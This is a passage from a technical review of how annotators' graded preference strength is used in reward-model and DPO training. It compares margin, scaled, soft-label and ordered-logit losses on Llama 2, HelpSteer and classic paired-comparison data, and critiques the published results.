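Multiplying β by 2.96 would make the margin result match plain Bradley-Terry for this pair. But for the 80/20 pair on which everyone says "slightly better", it would shrink the gap from 2.15 to 0.73, and A's share at an original β of 1 would be 67% instead of 80%. The margins were meant to produce this difference between the two pairs, so whether it counts as a distortion depends on what the reward should measure.

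The uneven stretching among pairs with the same grade is harder to defend. If everyone uses a margin of 3, a 55 to 45 split has a true gap of 0.20 but a fitted gap of 1.55, nearly eight times its true size. A true gap of 3 becomes 5.95, only about twice its true size. The margin loss therefore exaggerates the gaps from narrow majorities most, and sampling error is also largest for these gaps relative to their size.

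### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

The Llama 2 team, which collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, trained helpfulness reward models with no margin, small margins and large margins. Margins improved accuracy on pairs with clearly different responses. Larger margins improved it further but reduced accuracy on pairs with similar responses.

The margins also pushed reward scores towards the extremes, and the scores began to split into two groups, more so with the larger margins. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this change. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

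The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, so the grades help identify which choices are predictable. Soft labels seem to call for caution, since 0.95 is much higher than the model's 80.7% agreement at the top grade, although some of that gap is the model's own error.

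Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit diminished with scale. It may also have mattered that, in the Llama 2 data, the share of pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply as the language models improved. Such pairs get the smallest margins, so grade-based margins would have less effect in later rounds.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

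HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from NVIDIA, allows a direct comparison of the plain, margin and scaled losses on human grades. Annotators chose the better of two responses and graded it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements differed widely, and a further 22% for which the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 training pairs, each with one winner and a grade from 1 to 3 that served as the margin or the weight.

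This cleaning removes most of the disagreement in the 80/20 example. With one label per pair, the three losses act through the trade-offs the network makes between pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe the scaled loss as equivalent to repeating the strongly graded pairs in the data, so when two pairs conflict, the network tends to favor the one with the stronger grade.

They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that measures how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. They repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0% before this further training.

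| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best both times, by 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the margin loss gained little or nothing over the plain loss. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers evaluated several checkpoints on RewardBench for each setting, reported only the best, and gave no confidence intervals. Results by category were also mixed. When training started from the chat model, the plain loss did best on reasoning, with 97.9% against 96.0% for the scaled loss and 94.8% for the margin loss.

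To explain why margins did worse, they gave an example in which a model gives A a lead of 1 and the grade sets a margin of 3. The margin loss is then 2.13, compared with 0.31 for the plain loss, and they worry that the higher loss could lead the model to "optimize away from the correct predictions". This can't happen for the pair itself, because the gradient widens the correct lead. Any harm would have to come from other pairs that share the same features.

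Their other explanation is more convincing. Annotators make more mistakes on slight differences, and the scaled loss gives those labels the least weight. But a mistaken "much better" label does three times as much damage.

The source of the grades also mattered. The same annotators had rated each response separately, and subtracting one rating from the other gives a measure of strength. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 produce a margin of 3. When the researchers trained the ratings model further with the scaled loss on these differences, it scored 92.9%, slightly lower than before. Using direct comparisons instead raised its score to 93.7%. This is unsurprising, since the model had already learned from the ratings, and the direct comparisons gave it new information.

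The ratings model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, but the best reward model gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.7. That model combined the scaled loss with a step that exaggerated the change in the network's weights. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The model still worked well in reinforcement learning with a tuned penalty, so a wide range of scores doesn't by itself make a reward model unusable.

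The DPO versions of the three losses performed almost identically. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% for the plain, margin and scaled losses, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call the scaled version the best, but it has a visible lead only on MT-Bench, which they also used to choose checkpoints. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions scored out of ten, and the scaled version scored 8.74, against 8.66 and 8.58.

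The small β may explain why margins made so little difference. The best margin run used β = 0.001, so a reward gap of 3 would require the log-odds of the two responses to change by 3,000. The gap instead stays near zero, and the push stays near σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades. The margin then acts as a mild weight, with the strongest grade counting only 1.3 times as much as the weakest.

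### Strength estimated by a model

Most preference datasets have no grades, so some researchers estimate preference strength with a model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, showing each model the pairs in a different order. They used the average of the ten reward gaps for each pair as its preference strength. A refusal to give out a singer's home address beat a compliant answer by 9.16 on average. The two questions about a running routine mentioned earlier differed by 0.003.

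About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the models disagreed with the human label even after training on it. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strengths, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The estimate is therefore a good predictor of whether another model will agree with a label. But it measures how far apart reward models score two responses, which can differ from how much better a person thinks one of them is.

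The researchers divided the training pairs into ten groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each group to see what it contributed. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing, but reversing the labels made that data useful. The next two groups produced models close to chance. The other six produced good models, though the best didn't come from the strongest group.

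On the strongest group, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on new data rose. The researchers concluded that the models were learning surface patterns. Adding margins improved results on this group only slightly, while soft labels helped much more. This fits the gradients above, since a margin pushes for an even wider gap on pairs that are already easy, while a soft label limits the gap. The soft labels came from label smoothing, which moves every target slightly away from certainty, so this result doesn't show whether using grades helps.

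Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report that margins improved performance more clearly elsewhere. Their loss is presumably misprinted, because it has the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on the gradient.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade HH-RLHF pairs on a scale modelled on Llama 2's. Training with these grades as margins raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set. They call this a substantial improvement, which seems overstated for gains of about one point.

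They then propose a margin that doesn't require grades. Pairs with a gap below the average for their training batch get that average as their margin, and the others get none. If the average is 3, a pair just below it receives a push of about 0.5 and a pair just above it a push of about 0.05. The rule widens below-average gaps whether the preference is strong or weak, and the target rises as the gaps grow. It may help a reward model separate responses more decisively, but it adds no information about preference strength.

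### Margins in DPO

Khorasani and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of strength-based DPO losses. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, which has 36,299 usable comparisons and is a larger successor to HelpSteer2. They used a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, counting ties as half a win.

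Three of the losses use the grades in ways already described. Fixed-margin DPO subtracts margins of 1, 2 and 3, and ODPO (DPO with an offset) subtracts 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. MMPO (margin matching preference optimization) uses soft labels of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with 95% intervals.

| Loss | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
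|---|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| MMPO | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) |
| Margins with a learned prompt scale | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

Fixed margins made no detectable difference for the smaller model. They helped the larger model slightly, raising its average reward by 0.32, but the interval for that difference included zero. The intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. Each model was trained once, and a different random seed might change the results as much as the margins did.

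MMPO's poor results are weak evidence against soft labels, because a target of 0.999 is almost a hard win. The researchers tried four settings on a separate set of prompts and chose the one closest to ordinary DPO, which was also the last on their list.

None of the runs with ordinary DPO rewards gave every pair the same margin regardless of grade, so part of the larger model's gain could come from pushing harder on all pairs rather than from the grades. In an early experiment, most reward gaps were still short of their margins, so the margins were still pushing most pairs further apart. At β = 0.05, reaching a margin of 3 requires a change of 60 in the log-odds. For two responses of about 365 tokens, the median length here, each token must become about 8% more likely in the winner and about 8% less likely in the loser.

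The last two rows of the table use a prompt scale, s, which changes the loss to

−log σ( (d − m) / s )

A large scale makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap is just above or just below its margin. The scale is meant to account for prompts, such as vague ones, that produce noisier judgements. To estimate it, the researchers trained five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured how far the gaps on the remaining prompts exceeded or fell short of their margins. A small network then learned to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, with gaps that fell short of their margins favouring a larger scale.

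In principle, known margins can distinguish a large gap from low noise, which plain choices can't do. Suppose the quantity inside σ were known for two comparisons of the same pair, with margins of 1 and 3. The two values would differ by 2/s, which determines the scale s and then the gap. With only one comparison, any scale fits if the gap changes to match. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind and find that only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their data meet it, apart from one pair that compares a response with itself. Even for those prompts, the labels don't give the quantity inside σ directly. The researchers acknowledge that the learned scale may therefore reflect the auxiliary models' errors as much as the annotators' noise.

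The learned scale seemed to improve training. With it, the larger model won 65.3% of comparisons, versus 56.6% with a constant scale. Both results used the length adjustment, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. In a direct match, the learned-scale version won 57.7%, with an interval of 54.3% to 61.0%. Learning the scale also required training five extra models.

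SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores grades, won 58.9% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO at the larger size. That is more than fixed-margin DPO and slightly more than the length-adjusted margins with a constant scale. The order changed on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Length-adjusted win rates there were 15.3% for SimPO, 16.4% for ordinary DPO, 17.8% for the length-adjusted margins with a constant scale and 21.6% with the learned scale.

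## Stated strength as an ordered category

A developer who uses margins, weights or soft labels has to decide in advance how much "significantly better" should count. An older statistical approach treats the grade as an outcome to predict and estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. It extends the Rao-Kupper threshold for ties to a scale with any number of grades.

### Cutting a noisy gap into grades

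As in the Rao-Kupper model, the annotator perceives the reward gap d plus logistic noise. Thresholds c_1 < c_2 < … < c_(J−1) divide the possible gaps into J intervals, running from "A much worse" to "A much better". The annotator reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived gap. The probability of grade k or lower is σ(c_k − d), so

P(grade k) = σ(c_k − d) − σ(c_(k−1) − d),

where c_0 is minus infinity and c_J is plus infinity. This is the ordered logit model. If it doesn't matter which response we label A, the thresholds are symmetric, with one at −c for every one at c.

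With two grades and a threshold at 0, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With three grades and thresholds at −α and α, the middle grade is a tie, and the probability that A wins is 1 − σ(α − d) = σ(d − α), which is the Rao-Kupper formula.

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) fits the model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-grade scale. The estimated thresholds are ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The best ribbon, number 3, has a merit of 0.887 and the worst, number 4, has −1.048, a gap of 1.935. The probability of a strong preference for ribbon 3 over ribbon 4 is therefore 1 − σ(2.40 − 1.935), or 38.6%.

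| Grade | Probability | Expected out of 30 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for ribbon 4 | 1.3% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Moderate preference for ribbon 4 | 4.6% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mild preference for ribbon 4 | 3.2% | 0.9 | 0 |
| No preference | 8.2% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mild preference for ribbon 3 | 7.6% | 2.3 | 1 |
| Moderate preference for ribbon 3 | 36.5% | 11.0 | 13 |
| Strong preference for ribbon 3 | 38.6% | 11.6 | 12 |

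The grade "mild" covers a range of 0.46 and "moderate" a range of 1.57, so evenly spaced margins of 1, 2 and 3 would have misrepresented how the secretaries used the scale.

The gap can also still be read as the log-odds of choice, which isn't true under a margin loss. The perceived gap is above zero with probability σ(1.935), so 87% of the secretaries would pick ribbon 3 if they had to choose and followed even a faint impression.

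Agresti fitted a second model, which applies the logistic curve to the odds between neighbouring grades. With three grades, this becomes the Davidson model (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). Agresti's two models fit the ribbon data about equally well, as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models did on chatbot votes.

### What a grade teaches the reward model

The gradient from a label pushes the reward gap in A's favour by the model's probability of a lower grade minus its probability of a higher one. With Agresti's thresholds, a single "mild" label for A fits best at a gap of 0.60, the middle of its interval. If the gap is already 2, the label pulls the rewards together with a gradient of magnitude 0.60. A "strong" label has no upper limit, so it always pushes the rewards further apart.

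If the model is right and the thresholds are known, grades give more information than plain choices. At equal rewards, one seven-grade judgement gives Fisher information of 0.323 about the reward gap, compared with 0.250 for a forced choice. At a gap of 2, the figures are 0.296 and 0.105, so one graded judgement is as informative as 2.8 forced choices. As with the tie option in the Rao-Kupper model, the advantage grows with the gap.

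Suppose 98% of annotators mildly prefer the corrected text in the earlier example of the trivial spelling mistake, and 2% mildly prefer the other. With Agresti's thresholds, the ordered logit model's best-fitting gap is 0.58 for this pair and 2.70 for a pair where 70% of annotators strongly prefer one text and 30% strongly prefer the other. None of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses gives the second pair the larger gap.

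But the model describes the first pair badly. The fitted gap of 0.58 reflects how slight the preference is, so the model predicts that 64% of annotators prefer the corrected text, when 98% do. It assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, so it can't represent a difference that is small but obvious to everyone.

### The claim to be first

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models with the ordered logit model and call the result the "first principled mathematical framework" for graded preferences in reward modelling. They also write that ordinal regression methods, which predict ordered categories, had "not been applied to preference learning".

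The second claim is wrong if preference learning includes paired comparisons. Agresti wrote down the same likelihood in 1992, with one merit parameter per ribbon instead of a reward model's neural network. Afsharrad and colleagues cite neither Agresti nor the 1986 paper by Tutz that he credits, *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response*.

Within reward modelling the claim is more defensible. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) had already formally defined graded feedback, but it trains with a cross-entropy loss on numerical labels, which amounts to using soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues add a way to learn the thresholds together with the rewards of a large network, and a set of experiments.

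### Two losses, and a scale that runs away

They test two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(grade k). The second, the all-threshold loss, turns a grade into yes-or-no answers about whether the gap exceeds each threshold. On a seven-grade scale, "A slightly better" means yes for the four lower thresholds and no for the two upper ones. The loss is the sum of six ordinary logistic losses, one per answer.

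These answers aren't independent, since a gap above the fourth threshold must also be above the third. This resembles rank breaking. If annotators follow the ordered logit model, the true gap still minimizes each of the six expected losses, so the estimate is consistent but can be less precise. With Agresti's thresholds, the all-threshold loss keeps nearly all the information at a gap of 0 and about 82% at a gap of 2.

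Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, prove that with unlimited data, minimizing either loss gives grade predictions with the smallest possible average absolute error, even if the ordered logit model is false. But their main result allows the position of every threshold relative to the score to vary freely from one input to the next. A reward model with a single set of thresholds is more restricted.

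The all-threshold formula in the 2026 paper places the positive grades one interval too low, so "slightly better" shares an interval with a tie. This is presumably a misprint, but if the code contains the same error, it would put the all-threshold loss at a disadvantage.

Learning the thresholds can leave the loss with no best finite solution. Suppose a flexible network has placed every training pair inside the interval for its grade. Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above one keeps every pair in its interval but moves it further from the edges, so the loss falls. For example, a reward difference of 0.60, with thresholds at 0.37 and 0.83, gives the "mild" grade a probability of only 11%. Multiplying everything by ten raises this to 82%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows.

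Their remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout a training run without this penalty, but stabilized when λ was 0.1 or 1.

The penalty doesn't quite guarantee the finite solution that the paper claims. The top grade has no upper threshold, so a network that can adjust the pairs in that grade separately would still lower the loss by widening their gaps forever. The method also still needs manual tuning, but of λ instead of the margins. The best value of λ varied between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset.

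### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for eight passes through the data. Both datasets have seven grades, from −3 to +3. They compared three versions of their method with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Two versions use the likelihood, one with symmetric thresholds and the other with six thresholds learned separately. The third uses the all-threshold loss, also with six separate thresholds.

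Every reward model was tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a benchmark designed around subtle errors and differences in style. The table compares the symmetric likelihood's average score with that of the best of the three older losses.

| Training data | Base model | RM-Bench: symmetric likelihood | RM-Bench: best older loss | RewardBench: symmetric likelihood | RewardBench: best older loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
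| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) |

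The symmetric likelihood had the highest average of all six methods in seven of the twelve settings, an older loss in four, and the all-threshold loss in one. This is a good record, but not consistent enough to support the paper's claim that its methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines".

Comparing the symmetric likelihood with whichever older loss did best is a harsh test, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Over all twelve settings, the symmetric likelihood averages 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels. The other two ordinal versions, the all-threshold loss (68.0%) and the likelihood with separate thresholds (67.6%), trail the scaled and margin losses, so the ordinal approach alone doesn't explain the lead.

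The version with separate thresholds scored up to 8 points lower than the one with symmetric thresholds, and unstable training seems a likelier cause than the one Afsharrad and colleagues suggest, which is that annotators grade symmetrically. If annotators did, the version with separate thresholds should have learned nearly symmetric ones and done about as well, since it has only three more parameters and HelpSteer2 alone provides 8,677 training pairs.

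The evidence is also weaker than the number of settings, twelve, implies, because each method produced only six reward models, each tested on both benchmarks, and every run used the same random seed. The tables have no plain Bradley-Terry baseline, so they don't show whether using the grades helped.

### Predicting the grade itself

A reward model with thresholds can also predict which grade an annotator will choose. The paper's text reports about 55% exact predictions and 85% within one grade on the HelpSteer3 validation set, with Llama as the base model. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the symmetric likelihood predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and was within one grade for 72.5%.

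The two results don't contradict each other, because the datasets differ, but the lower scores are a more cautious estimate of the method's accuracy. The same model scored 60.2% and 95.7% on its HelpSteer2 training pairs, so it had learned a good deal that didn't carry over to new pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues then asked whether a developer could train with an older loss and add thresholds afterwards. They froze the reward models, fitted thresholds to the gaps, and tested the predictions on the same 448 pairs.

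| Training loss | Average error in grades | Exact | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric likelihood | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning the thresholds during training is essential. But two of the three older losses did worse than picking one of the seven grades at random (14.3% accuracy), probably because the researchers fitted the added thresholds to the training pairs. Repeated passes through the data had likely widened the score gaps on those pairs, so the fitted thresholds would be too far apart for new pairs. Fitting them on pairs the network hadn't seen would be a fairer test.

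### Size of errors and noisy labels

Another experiment used RewardBench to compare the symmetric likelihood with plain Bradley-Terry training. When the Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair incorrectly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average. The model trained with the symmetric likelihood averaged 0.50 points, and none of its errors exceeded about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that this would make reinforcement learning safer, because confident errors do the most harm.

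The comparison uses raw reward units, however, and the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry model's rewards by 7.6 would give the same average error without changing any rankings. A developer makes much the same adjustment when tuning the penalty strength β. To show that the errors are less confident, the researchers would have to compare them with the reward gaps on pairs that each model ranks correctly.

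The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell from 433 to 282. But 282 errors in 2,985 tasks would mean an accuracy of 91%, while the benchmark table lists this method at 84.3% on average and only 80.4% on reasoning, the largest category. The two analyses may have used different checkpoints.

The researchers also retrained the Llama model on corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. In one test they moved grades up or down by one step with equal probability, and in another they replaced grades with random ones.

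| Share of labels corrupted | One-step shift: RewardBench / RM-Bench | Random grade: RewardBench / RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% / 65.4% | 84.3% / 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% / 67.3% | 80.4% / 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% / 66.9% | 75.7% / 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% / 65.5% | 72.2% / 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% / 64.7% | 53.2% / 45.2% |

The one-step shifts did little damage, which the paper attributes to thresholds that absorb systematic bias. But these shifts aren't systematic, because they go in both directions equally often. They also never reverse a preference. At worst, they turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, so the labels still show which response is better in most pairs, and that is all the benchmarks measure. A test of systematic bias would make some annotators consistently more generous than others.

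In the shifted results, RewardBench averages ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and Afsharrad and colleagues say these aren't meaningfully different from the clean result. By that standard, most of the leads in the benchmark table aren't meaningful either.

They also write out a DPO version of both losses, using the scaled log-probability ratio as the reward, but leave testing it to later work.

### Grading one response at a time

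*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses ordered categories, but applies them to single responses. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and records the probability of each digit. It can be trained on plain choices. The loss is the negative log probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating, treating the two ratings as independent draws.

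Suppose the model gives A a rating of 7 or 8 with equal probability, and B a rating of 6 or 7. A's rating is higher 75% of the time, and the two are equal the other 25%. As with margins on forced-choice data, the loss has no term for ties, so training lowers their probability by moving the ratings apart. If the model put all its probability on a 7 for both responses, the observed preference would have probability zero and the loss would be infinite, so the model can't confidently rate two responses as equally good.

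The final reward is the average rating, so it always lies between 1 and 9 and isn't a log-odds of choice, but it can represent absolute quality, which pairwise comparisons don't determine. To anchor the scale, training also uses labels of bad, normal or good for individual responses, and the model learns to rate these responses in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, respectively.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. A more informative baseline is the same Qwen model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower.

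On role-playing dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 68.1% overall, barely above the 67.9% for a margin loss. Adding the quality labels helped more than changing the loss did, raising the method's score to 70.2%.

### One set of thresholds for everyone

The ordered logit reward model learns its thresholds from data but applies the same thresholds to every annotator and prompt. This can distort the reward gaps it learns even when all annotators perceive the gaps between responses identically.

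Suppose the true gap is 2 and the model uses Agresti's thresholds of 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40. The fitted gap is 1.07 if the annotators are strict, with thresholds twice as high, and 3.05 if they are generous, with thresholds half as high. Under the model's assumptions, forced choices from either group would give the correct gap of 2, because the threshold between preferring A and preferring B stays at zero.

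If strict and generous annotators are spread evenly over the data, much of the difference in their grading averages out. But if one group grades mostly code and the other mostly poetry, the network can learn that difference as a difference in quality.

Treating one person's repeated judgements as independent also makes the results look more certain than they are. Agresti had 53 students compare three colas in pairs on a five-grade scale. An analysis that assumed independence gave fairly clear evidence that the drinks differed (a p-value of about 0.02), but accounting for each student having judged all three pairs raised the p-value to about 0.18.

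Cattelan describes models that relax the shared thresholds by letting them depend on characteristics of the annotator, vary randomly between people, or differ between groups inferred from the data. Other models let the thresholds depend on the items under comparison, which for a reward model could mean the prompt. To estimate thresholds for individual annotators, a developer needs enough grades from each person and a record of who gave each one.

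## What a stated strength measures

Margins, weights, soft labels and ordered categories all treat an annotator's grade as evidence about the reward gap. The quality of that evidence depends on the question the annotator answered and on what the developer wants the reward to represent.

### Four quantities in two examples

A graded preference involves four quantities that are easy to confuse: stated strength (how much better the annotator thinks the preferred response is), stated confidence (how sure the annotator is of the choice), the share of annotators who would make the same choice, and the reward gap that training fits to the labels. The table compares two pairs of responses. In one, response A corrects a typo in response B. In the other, A and B take opposite sides on a political question.

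| | Corrected typo | Political answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each annotator's preference | Very slight | Very strong |
| Confidence of each annotator | Near certain | Near certain |
| Share who prefer A | 98% | 70% |
| Bradley-Terry gap | 3.89 | 0.85 |

The Bradley-Terry gap depends only on agreement, so it is more than four times as large for the typo as for the political answer. These gaps are correct if the reward is meant to predict choices, but they are in the wrong order if it is meant to show how much a difference matters.

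Adding stated strength therefore changes what the reward measures. The ordered logit model reversed which of the two gaps was larger, but only by underestimating how many annotators prefer the corrected text. A single gap can't represent both agreement and importance when the two differ this much.

An annotator can have low confidence about which answer is better even when the difference between them is large. Suppose an annotator without medical training reads two answers that give different doses of a drug. One of them must be dangerously wrong, but the annotator is only 60% sure which. If the right answer is worth 10 units more than the wrong one, the expected difference is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units. A grade of "slightly better" from this annotator would look the same in the data as a "slightly better" given because of a typo.

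An annotator's confidence, even when stated accurately, may not match the share of annotators who agree. Everyone who judges the political answers is sure of their own preference, yet 30% disagree with the majority. To get a soft label for the Bradley-Terry model, a developer would have to ask annotators what share of other people would make the same choice.

### The wording of the scales

The lowest grade on the Llama 2 scale, "negligibly better/unsure", combines low strength with low confidence. The annotator with the two drug doses could reasonably choose either that grade or "significantly better".

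HelpSteer2-Preference asks only for strength and ties each grade to particular kinds of flaw. "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other isn't. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference, and the guidelines rule it out when the responses differ in correctness or in following the prompt. A response that only corrects a typo in the other is therefore slightly better, and so is a political response that the annotator agrees with, even strongly, as long as both responses are accurate and do what the prompt asks.

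These grades measure the severity of flaws as NVIDIA's guidelines define it. They aren't meant to measure how much an annotator cares. The grades have a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the helpfulness ratings that the same annotators gave the two responses.

Under the guidelines, annotators should also choose the shorter response when two are otherwise tied, so some "slightly better" labels reflect only length. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to score a difference in length as a difference in quality.

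Annotators often disagreed about direction, strength or both. The raw judgements scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements are penalized most. The cleaning described earlier, which keeps the three most similar judgements and drops pairs on which even those differ widely, raised the score to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The score was bound to rise because these filters remove disagreement.

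The cleaning can also hide a divided opinion. Suppose two of three annotators judging the political answers call A much better and the third calls B much better. The rule drops the pair. If five annotators split three to two with the same strong grades, the three most similar judgements agree exactly, so the pair enters the data as "much better", just as it would if all five had agreed.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

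In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues published an audit of whether strong grades in HelpSteer3 predict agreement with another annotator. For each pair with at least three judgements, they held out each annotator's judgement in turn. If the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged those annotators' grades, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for the strongest grade, and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that response too.

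| Average grade of the other annotators | Held-out judgements | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

High and low grades differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3. The difference was similar in a larger part of the dataset, at 4.2 points.

The perfect agreement looks suspicious because, with more than 2,000 judgements in the high group, we would expect at least one careless click or strongly held minority view. The published counts may explain it. They fit a set of 2,467 pairs with exactly three judgements each, of which 2,349 were unanimous in direction and 118 split two to one. All 118 dissenting votes fall in the low group.

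The HelpSteer2 cleaning rule would produce this pattern. It allows the three judgements to differ by at most two steps on the scale from −3 to 3, so a two-to-one split can remain only if two annotators call one response slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better. If the HelpSteer3 judgements went through the same filter before release, the 100% figures result from the filter and are not evidence about the annotators. The filter would also have removed pairs on which annotators held strong but opposing preferences, like the political answers, and those pairs would have been the best test of whether strength predicts agreement.

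Even without this problem, the audit couldn't show that the grades are evenly spaced. It shows only that agreement is higher in the groups above the lowest one. Counting the top grade as 10 instead of 3 would fit the results just as well.

The audit also doesn't show what probability a grade should stand for. It includes a judgement only when the other annotators agree, which favours easy pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split annotators 98 to 2 and the other half split them 60 to 40. Two annotators chosen at random agree 74% of the time, but when two agree, a third agrees with them 82% of the time. The 96.35% for low grades is therefore probably too high to use as a soft label for "slightly better".

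Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that the audit can't distinguish a large reward gap from a modest gap on a prompt where judgements are less noisy.

### When margins separate the gap from the noise

The same paper has a theorem about when the two can be distinguished. In the loss with a margin m and a scale s for each prompt's noise, the quantity inside the logistic function is

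t = (d − m) / s

The theorem takes the values of t and m as known and asks whether they determine the gap d and the scale s.

Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, show how this can work. If the gaps are 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C, and the scale s is 2, then margins of 1, 1 and 3 make all three values of t equal 0.5. Adding the t values for A–B and B–C and subtracting the one for A–C cancels the gaps, because the gap between A and C is always the sum of the other two. This leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/s, or 1/s. The t values combine to 0.5, so the scale must be 2, and the gaps can then be calculated from the scale, the margins and the t values.

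The margins also cancel if they are 1, 1 and 2. The values of t are then 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which also fit a scale of 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. In general, the scale can be determined unless we can assign each response a number so that every margin equals the winner's number minus the loser's. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 do this for margins of 1, 1 and 2, but no numbers do it for margins of 1, 1 and 3.

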